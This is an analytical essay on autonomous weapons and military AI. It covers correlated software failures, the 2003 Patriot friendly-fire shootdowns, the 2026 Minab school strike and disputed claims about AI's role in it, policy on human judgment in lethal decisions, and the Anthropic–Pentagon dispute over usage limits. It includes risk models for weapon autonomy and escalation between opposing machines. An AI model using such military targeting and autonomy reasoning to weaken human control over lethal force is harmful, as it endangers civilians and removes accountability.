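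*Machine Failing* objects to the scope of both theories when applied to weapons that depend on software, and instead examines how armed forces buy systems and develop code. Hawley's experience supports this focus. The Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements first and leaves most of the serious testing until a system is nearly complete. If a test then shows that operators misread a display, there is rarely time or money to redesign it, and even a very careful unit has to use the display as built.

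### How much damage can one fault do?

Scharre applies Perrow's theory to weapons that choose their own targets. He assumes that such a weapon works properly under most conditions, then asks how much harm it could do before a person stopped it. He compares four weapons that attack radars, two of them hypothetical. Suppose that all four have the same fault and mistake friendly radars for enemy ones:

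| Weapon | Freedom to search | Likely damage from the fault |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes of flight, towards a radar a person has chosen | One wrong target near the intended one |
| Harpy drone, which destroys itself in the attack | More than 2.5 hours over a wide area | One wrong target anywhere in that area |
| Reusable drone that asks before each attack | Many hours over a wide area | One wrong target, if the operator then stops it |
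| Reusable drone that doesn't ask | Many hours over a wide area | A wrong target for every missile it carries |

The last two drones could have identical sensors and software. Scharre's case for keeping a person involved is therefore that they can stop the second and third errors, even though they often don't prevent the first. The person acts as a fail-safe, which limits the damage once a system has failed.

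Scharre's comparison depends on somebody noticing the first error, but a strike on the wrong target can look like a success. The comparison is strongest where mistakes are obvious, such as when a friendly unit reports that it is under attack.

### One hundred copies of the same software

Scharre also warns that identical weapons can fail together. Suppose that 100 crews each have a 1 percent chance of attacking a wrong target on a given day, and that their errors are independent. The chance of exactly *k* errors is:

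P(*k*) = (number of ways to choose *k* crews from 100) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*)

Suppose 100 machines run the same software, and on 1 percent of days some condition, such as an unusual radar signal, makes all of them attack a wrong target.

| On a given day | 100 independent crews | 100 identical machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no errors | 37% | 99% |
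| Chance of exactly one error | 37% | 0% |
| Chance of five or more errors | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of 100 errors at once | 1 in 10^200 | 1% |

The machines and the crews make the same number of errors on average, but only the machines can realistically cause a disaster across a whole front. The machines also look safer in a short trial, because in a 30-day exercise they have a 74 percent chance of making no errors, while the crews are almost certain to make some.

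An armed force could run one program on half of the machines and a different one on the other half. If the two programs fail independently, the chance that all 100 machines fail on the same day drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least 50 fail rises to almost 2 in 100. Two programs also cost more to maintain, and if both were trained on the same images, they may share faults.

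Using the same software on many drones can also make them miss the same targets. Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, as saying that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Suppose a drone misses half of all camouflaged vehicles. If four drones had independent chances of finding the same vehicle, all four would miss it only about 6 percent of the time. But if they run the same software and see the vehicle from the same side, the fourth will probably miss it when the first does.

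One advantage of identical software is that a single correction can repair every copy. Human errors are less uniform than software errors, but they aren't fully independent. Crews with the same training can make the same mistake, as happened with Patriot.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, and in its automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much more crowded skies, where it is easier to mistake one object for another.

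The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. It changed its mind after the system fired at Iraqi Scud missiles in that mode during the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step. Afterwards, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired at nine ballistic missiles, apparently successfully each time. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights over the same period. The Defense Science Board (2005) concluded that a largely automatic procedure, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not conditions in which friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. It estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, enough for even very rare errors to cause shootdowns.

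Patriot's first victims were the two crew members of a British Tornado, early on March 23, Kuwait time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the sequence:

1. The Tornado's transponder, which answers coded radio signals to show that an aircraft is friendly, had a fault, probably a loss of power. The cockpit displayed no warning.
2. As the Tornado began its descent to its base, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
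3. The battery sent an encrypted identification signal and got no answer. It lacked the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.
4. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air traffic.
5. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little emphasis on recognising false alarms. They fired, as the rules allowed.

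The British inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, but it uses the word to mean that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. A person authorised the shot. US Central Command's investigation blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in what *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) calls "perceived self-defense". If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

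Commanders now wanted a second look before any shot, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which let Patriot stay in automatic mode without firing. On April 2, this precaution contributed to the next accident. Radar interference made the system show a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either didn't know or had forgotten, so this was in effect an order to fire. The interceptor found no ballistic missile when it switched on its own seeker. Hawley thinks it then found a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be nearby. The interceptor hit the jet and killed the pilot.

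The precaution didn't cause the false track, and without it the battery might have fired sooner. But it gave an ordinary word a dangerous second meaning that depended on a setting elsewhere, which is very close to what Perrow described.

The Tornado case gives more support to the high-reliability view. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it "predicted everything that happened". Hawley could predict the kinds of error but not when they would occur. A more attentive army could have corrected several of these faults, and any one correction might have saved the crew.

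Two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. Scharre still sees the cases as evidence for human control, because people stopped the firing after each error, while a fully automatic version could have repeated the Tornado mistake many times. The Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, and they didn't fire again during the invasion. That prevented more shootdowns but also largely removed Patriot from the war.

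### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, has identified by name at least 157 people killed, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The local prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, including a fetus, after an earlier official count of 168. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to Egypt Independent, and Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives at least 175.

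The school stood next to or inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show the site gained separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The American target database still listed the building as a naval facility.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation into how this happened. In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

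The military reportedly used seven-year-old images. If so, they dated from about 2019 and may already have shown the entrances and the play area. Newer images would have helped, but comparing the old images with even older ones might have helped too.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes the checks that should have caught the error. The compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades, and military lawyers review that list. In the last day or two before a strike, people look at each target again and can ask for software to compare satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab, or whether Central Command used a separate, optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

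*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The pace may have weakened the final checks at Minab, but it can't explain why the analyst's note had gone unread for years.

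The United States has publicly acknowledged little. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. In March, an unnamed official said a preliminary assessment had put the United States at fault (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). Airwars records that by June the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, but in early July AP (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. Members of Congress demanded their release later that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings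 from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

### Did AI contribute?

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame the people who compiled the target list. They say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, but the Minab compound was fixed and already known. Crootof blames the Pentagon as an institution and compares Minab with earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified people in 2021. Those cases show that the military can make terrible targeting errors without the AI systems it used in Iran.

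Other accounts give AI a larger role. Klare reports officials' statements that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, states that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither claim shows that the software selected the school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, makes the most direct allegation. It reports that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review named overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old images and staffing cuts, although its headline mentions only AI.

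These accounts are partly compatible. People could have created the wrong entry years earlier, and commanders could then have relied on software for checks that analysts used to do. The Pentagon would have to publish how the school got on the strike list, and which checks people skipped because they had Maven, to settle the matter.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for software that searches for new information about each site, but less clear for Maven's image recognition. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Those figures are old, and they measure whether the software can name an object,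 which is a different skill from noticing that a wall is new.

The broader claim that AI makes strikes more accurate also lacks public evidence. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in civilian deaths after the military adopted Maven doesn't prove that Maven caused the rise, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

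### Why no confidence score reveals a stale record

A machine calculates its confidence score from the data it has, so the score can't show whether the world has changed since the data was collected. Suppose software correctly identifies a two-storey building inside a military compound in a seven-year-old image, with 97 percent confidence. The database labels the building a "naval facility" and gives the correct coordinates. The missile then hits the building the planner selected, even if the building is no longer a naval facility.

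Better calibration wouldn't help, and neither would a monitor for unfamiliar input, because a school can look like any other building. The age of the record is a more useful warning. Suppose that 2 percent of target records become wrong each year. After seven years, the share that is still right is:

0.98^7 = 0.87

About 13 percent of the records would be wrong, or 130 in a list of 1,000, regardless of the software's confidence in each image. Most of these wouldn't be schools, and some would be empty buildings, where the error would waste a missile and might never be discovered.

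An outdated record also makes separate checks fail together, much as shared software does. If three reviewers with independent information would each catch 60 percent of wrong targets, only about 6 percent would get past all three. If all three read the same outdated entry and look at the same old image, the second and third will catch few errors that the first missed. Their agreement may also make the target seem more certain.

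A planning system could show the dates of the newest image and the last human check, and block a target when either is too old. Targeting experts have proposed connecting the separate databases and using software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag any conflict for a person to review. The Pentagon later announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a step in the same direction. The announcement doesn't show that Maven now checks the age of its records. Connecting the databases matters more than adding another model, because an agent that could read only the old database would repeat that database's error.

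### When opposing machines react to each other

So far, the unforeseen interactions have been between parts of one side's forces. In war, each side's machines also react to the enemy's, and neither side can examine the other's software beforehand.

Scharre's main example is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010. An automated program made sales in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to the sales and to each other. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. The causes are disputed, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. But according to several analyses, automated trading at least made the crash worse.

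A simple model shows how weapons could do something similar. Suppose that one side's drones fire *a* shots for each shot they receive, and the other side's fire *b*. Every full exchange multiplies the firing by *a* × *b*. If the product is below 1, a mistaken shot leads to a skirmish that dies out. If it is above 1, the firing grows until someone intervenes or the ammunition runs out.

Let *a* be 1.5. Against an enemy with *b* = 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the firing fades. Against one with *b* = 0.8, the product is 1.2. If each exchange takes two seconds, one mistaken shot grows like this:

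| Time since the first shot | Shots in the latest round |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 |
| 30 seconds | 15 |
| 60 seconds | 237 |

A supervisor would see little reason for alarm after ten seconds and might have lost control by the end of the minute. One side can't detect the danger by testing its own drones, because the danger depends on the enemy's value of *b*, which the enemy keeps secret and can change with a software update.

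Real forces are less regular than this model, and the flash crash is only an analogy. But a slower example occurred within a single coalition during the 2003 war. By Scharre's account, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 the day after the Tornado shootdown. The pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody died. If the F-16 had been a drone following the same rule, it could have fired sooner, and others like it might have attacked every Patriot radar that tracked them.

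Extra time can let a person use knowledge the machine lacks. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five and correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had only minutes, but two drones exchanging fire every two seconds would leave a person much less time.

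Stock exchanges now use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, they halted trading more than 1,000 times. No regulator can stop both sides in a war, so each would have to build limits into its own weapons, such as a maximum number of shots before a person must authorise more. A limit of ten shots would end the exchange of fire in the table within half a minute. But an enemy who learned of the limit could send ten cheap decoys, then attack while the weapons waited for permission.

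## When should a human have to decide?

American policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't require a person to approve every use of force. People can exercise that judgment when they approve a shot, launch a weapon, or decide where and for how long it may search. Some critics want a person to approve every strike, and others want to ban certain systems. Some analysts would instead let machines act alone where they make fewer mistakes than people or where waiting for a person would lead to deaths.

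### What American policy requires

The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, said at the time that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. It instead requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before troops receive them. The officials must confirm, among other things, that testing was realistic and that operators can understand the weapon's limits. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. The deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

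In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is misleading if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, because the directive allows weapons that pass review to attack without a person approving each target.

The directive is less clear about whether an operator must always be able to stop the weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, reads the standard as requiring that people can understand a system, intervene in it and override it. The directive's ethical principles call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but its definition of autonomous weapons also includes weapons that an operator can't override. If a drone loses its radio link during an attack, the operator can no longer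 stop it, and only the drone can end the attack.

The directive also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so it appears to leave out planning software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending it to any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them without further human intervention. The change would close a gap before such software becomes common, but it wouldn't cover Maven as the military describes it, because a person still approves each strike.

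President Trump ordered an update on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until September 3 and requires a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. The memorandum says military AI must be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it. It also calls for robustness, including under conditions the system was not designed for. This standard is demanding because no known method guarantees good performance on unfamiliar input.

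Congress may write parts of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would spell out what human judgment requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to allow supervision and human intervention, and record how they selected targets. The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could provide the error rates that outsiders now lack. A separate House bill, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility", with exceptions.

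Rules help only if people follow them. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow its own AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition and seeing through camouflage, two tasks in which a machine can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

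### Britain and the United Nations

British policy resembles American policy. Since 2022 the Ministry of Defence has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person might approve each shot or set limits beforehand.

Britain's Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. An August agreement with Ukraine lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data. The data could expose its systems to camouflage and decoys that no exercise would reproduce, although a different enemy may use different ones. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI.

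The main UN talks take place in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement, and no treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In 2019 the group endorsed a non-binding principle that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The group's 2023 mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement for the convention's 2026 review conference.

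### Must a machine notice its own failure?

The rules deal with stopping a weapon more fully than with recognising that something is wrong:

| | Notice its own failure | Stop safely | Report uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Partly: a weapon must respond if it can't keep to its limits | Yes: it must break off or ask the operator | No: it must show "system status" |
| White House memorandum | No: someone must be able to monitor it | Partly: someone must be able to correct it | No |
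| Senate committee draft | No: it must give its controllers enough data to monitor it | Yes: people must be able to end an attack, and fail-safes must allow manual control | Not specifically |
| British policy | Only through general principles, such as reliability | Only through general principles | Not specifically |
| UN talks | No binding rule | No binding rule | No binding rule |

The last column matters most for a human-machine team. "System status" can mean fuel, position and the state of the radio link, all of which can be normal while a drone attacks the wrong vehicle.

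A rule could require a weapon to show its confidence in each target, the age of the information behind it, and any difference between current conditions and test conditions. The confidence figure would be unreliable on unfamiliar input, but the other two don't depend on the weapon judging itself correctly. For example, if a weapon was tested only in deserts, its software can warn that the weapon is flying over snow.

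### Should a person approve every strike?

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that a person must make lethal decisions in close ground combat. He gives the example of a child crouching beside a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which from context and behaviour, while a machine compares an image with patterns it has learned. Ramos thinks more data and computing power won't remove this difference.

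Ramos's own experience gives the argument mixed support. In August 2009 the platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close. Ramos authorised fire, but it hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos made the mistake despite having plenty of context, and accepts that AI might have prevented it by flagging contradictions in the reports. But Ramos was able to take responsibility for the decision and did so immediately.

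The claim about context and the claim about responsibility need different tests. Whether a machine can interpret what is happening on a street as well as a soldier can is an empirical question. Ramos's view that AI "structurally cannot" do a soldier's job goes beyond the evidence, because AI keeps improving at tasks that depend on context. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on accuracy, so a more accurate machine doesn't weaken it.

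However, it is fair to hold a person responsible only if they had a real chance to catch the error. Witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. The experiments on reviewers support this warning, especially when reviewers see little besides the machine's answer. A reviewer with 20 seconds and no access to the original intelligence may take the blame for an error that nobody in that position could have found. Keating makes a similar point about the false report on the Chinese ship, where people were involved at every stage.

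The best reply is that if human review is poor, it should be improved by giving reviewers more time and independent information. A reviewer who misses one mistake may still stop the next. This argument is convincing for a fixed target such as a building, where an extra ten minutes rarely matters.

Senator Ruben Gallego has a different reason for keeping people involved. He told NOTUS that removing them makes killing, and therefore going to war, easier. But human approval alone does little to slow strikes, since US forces hit hundreds of targets a day in Iran under a policy that required it.

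### Can people decide before the launch?

The American government's position allows people to exercise their judgment in advance, by testing a weapon, limiting where and how long it may search, and ordering its use. The strongest argument for this is that such limits can control risk even when nobody approves each shot.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack warships in a patch of sea. Civilian ships enter the area at random, on average once every ten hours, and the drone mistakes one in ten of them for a warship and attacks it. If civilian ships arrive at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is:

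P(at least one) = 1 − *e*^(−*rt*)

| Time the drone may search | Chance that a civilian ship enters | Chance that the drone attacks one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2.5 hours | 22% | 2.5% |
| 10 hours | 63% | 9.5% |

The commander cuts the risk to about a twentieth by allowing half an hour instead of ten hours. A person who approved each attack but missed half of the mistakes would only halve the risk.

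But the commander has to know the amount of traffic and the drone's error rate. If a storm diverts ten times as many ships through the area, the risk over half an hour rises from 0.5 to 5 percent. If the enemy starts disguising its warships as fishing boats, the error rate measured in testing no longer applies.

The laws of war raise a stronger objection, because they require attackers to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't a military one. If nobody can reach the drone after launch, it has to detect this itself, an ability that current rules barely mention. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, according to Cole and Wilkinson. It was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. Somebody presumably decided to launch it, so a human decision at the start isn't enough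 without strict limits and a reliable way to stop the attack.

### When should a machine act alone?

Missile defence is the clearest case. Suppose ten missiles arrive together and a battery has 30 seconds to fire at them. If an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, the battery can fire at only six. The directive allows for this by exempting supervised defensive weapons, provided they fire at objects rather than people. Even Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to cause errors.

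The same battery may need different rules on different days. Imagine that waiting for approval gives each real missile an extra 10 percent chance of getting through and killing 30 people, an average cost of 3 lives. Approval also lowers the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft from 1 percent to 0.5 percent for each one that the radar tracks. With two people on board, that saves an average of 0.01 lives. If a share *s* of the tracks are missiles and the rest are friendly aircraft, waiting costs more lives than it saves when:

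3*s* > 0.01 × (1 − *s*)

On these invented numbers, the battery should fire by itself when more than about one track in 300 is a missile, as during a heavy attack. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot fired at only one ballistic missile for every 4,600 or so coalition flights, a ratio that favours waiting for a person except while an attack is under way. Changing modes has its own risks, as the Navy F/A-18 shootdown showed, because someone may forget which mode is on.

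Jamming and staffing are also reasons for autonomy. CSIS points out that most drones depend on a constant link to an operator and become useless when the enemy cuts it. A typical strike with one small drone also occupies three to six people. If a human must approve an attack, the enemy can stop it by jamming the link. But a drone that loses its link on the way to a depot and turns back has usually only missed an opportunity, whereas a defensive battery that holds its fire may lose the people it protects. Delay is therefore a much stronger argument for autonomy in defence than in most attacks.

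Some people would also let machines act alone wherever they make fewer errors. This is reasonable in principle, since a rule that knowingly causes more wrongful deaths needs a very good justification. But it is difficult to show that a machine makes fewer errors in the conditions where it will fight. The best planning software in DASH-3, for example, made far fewer errors than people, but it worked from data that its developers had carefully prepared. An average error rate also doesn't show whether the errors come one at a time or all at once, as they can when a hundred drones run the same program. The directive sets no error rate that a machine has to achieve, although it makes one official responsible for work on minimum thresholds.

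CSIS wants the military to expand autonomy in stages, starting in exercises and evaluating performance after each mission. It argues that Russia already uses autonomous systems and learns from every engagement, so endless caution also carries a risk. But it says in the same paper that no country has yet fielded a drone that can do everything by itself, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. Expanding autonomy may therefore be less urgent than CSIS suggests, but starting in exercises is sensible either way, because mistakes there rarely kill anyone.

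### Which systems would a ban cover?

In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that operate without human control and can't comply with the laws of war, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or are designed to attack people.

The argument from unpredictability fits the technical evidence well. If nobody can say how a weapon will respond to a new kind of vehicle, a commander can't judge whether using it is lawful. But every complex weapon is unpredictable to some degree, so a treaty would need to set a threshold and a way to test for it. The ban on attacking people is easier to apply and rests on the moral objection that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person. Better accuracy wouldn't address that objection, although someone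 who cares most about the number of deaths may reject it.

Opponents of a ban can reply that it would be hard to define and harder to check. Just Security calls the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap. An inspector can count missiles, but only a software setting may separate a drone that needs human approval from one that doesn't. States have banned useful weapons without perfect inspection, and in 1995 they banned blinding lasers before these were widely used. But blinding lasers offered much less military advantage than autonomy does, and a ban that Russia ignored would mainly restrict Russia's opponents.

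A ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons has broader support. The United States and China issued a joint statement on this in 2024, as Keating notes, and the Senate committee's draft would make the ban American law. Trials can't show that a machine is safe enough to make this decision, because they can't rule out very rare errors, and a single error could kill millions.

Such a ban covers only the last step. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed also banning AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee left that out. Neither version would stop an analyst from using a chatbot to write a false report that leads two nuclear powers towards war.

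### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to set its own limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. Pentagon policy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions.

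Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's objection to fully autonomous weapons in February. He argued that the most capable models weren't yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, but accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence.

The strongest reply is that authority over how AI is used in war should rest with elected leaders and the commanders under them, because they answer for how a country fights and a supplier doesn't. A supplier that can forbid one use might also withdraw its software during a war. The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which troops depend. CSIS likewise wants the government to own the software that directs drones, so that a chief executive can't interrupt its use.

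A government may have the right to decide, but that doesn't make the models reliable, and its decision could still be dangerous. There appears to be no public test of a frontier model selecting targets in a weapon, and language models sometimes give different answers when a user rewords a question. Anthropic's caution is reasonable until such tests exist, though the lack of them doesn't prove that the models would fail. That caution doesn't apply to every autonomous weapon, since a missile that homes in on radar signals needs no language model.

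The two sides could in principle agree on a test. They would have to choose the task, the conditions and an acceptable error rate, then let testers independent of both try to make the model fail. A new version of the model would need new tests.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's new drone headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, will show how well these checks work at speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants it to link troops directly with companies so they can change equipment in fast cycles. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the plan also moves decisions and money closer to front-line units. This command is separate from the regional one described in U.S. Southern Command's *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

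A memo of November 30 confirmed that the new command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and to win "the cost exchange". The wording Vincent quotes doesn't mention testing or human judgment, although the directive would still apply. Officials plan to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by December 31. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

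Fast changes let a unit correct a fault or respond to new camouflage within days, but they also make old test results less useful. If developers updated a drone's targeting software every two weeks, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure for each version, or 78,000 a year, to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials. A simulator could run that many for the software alone, but not for the software and its operators together. Meanwhile, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

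Hegseth's plan also creates careers for specialists in autonomous systems, and under the memo the services were to receive directions on these by December 4. These careers could matter as much as the equipment, because a specialist who works with the same drones for years has time to learn where they fail, and many Patriot soldiers did not have that time.
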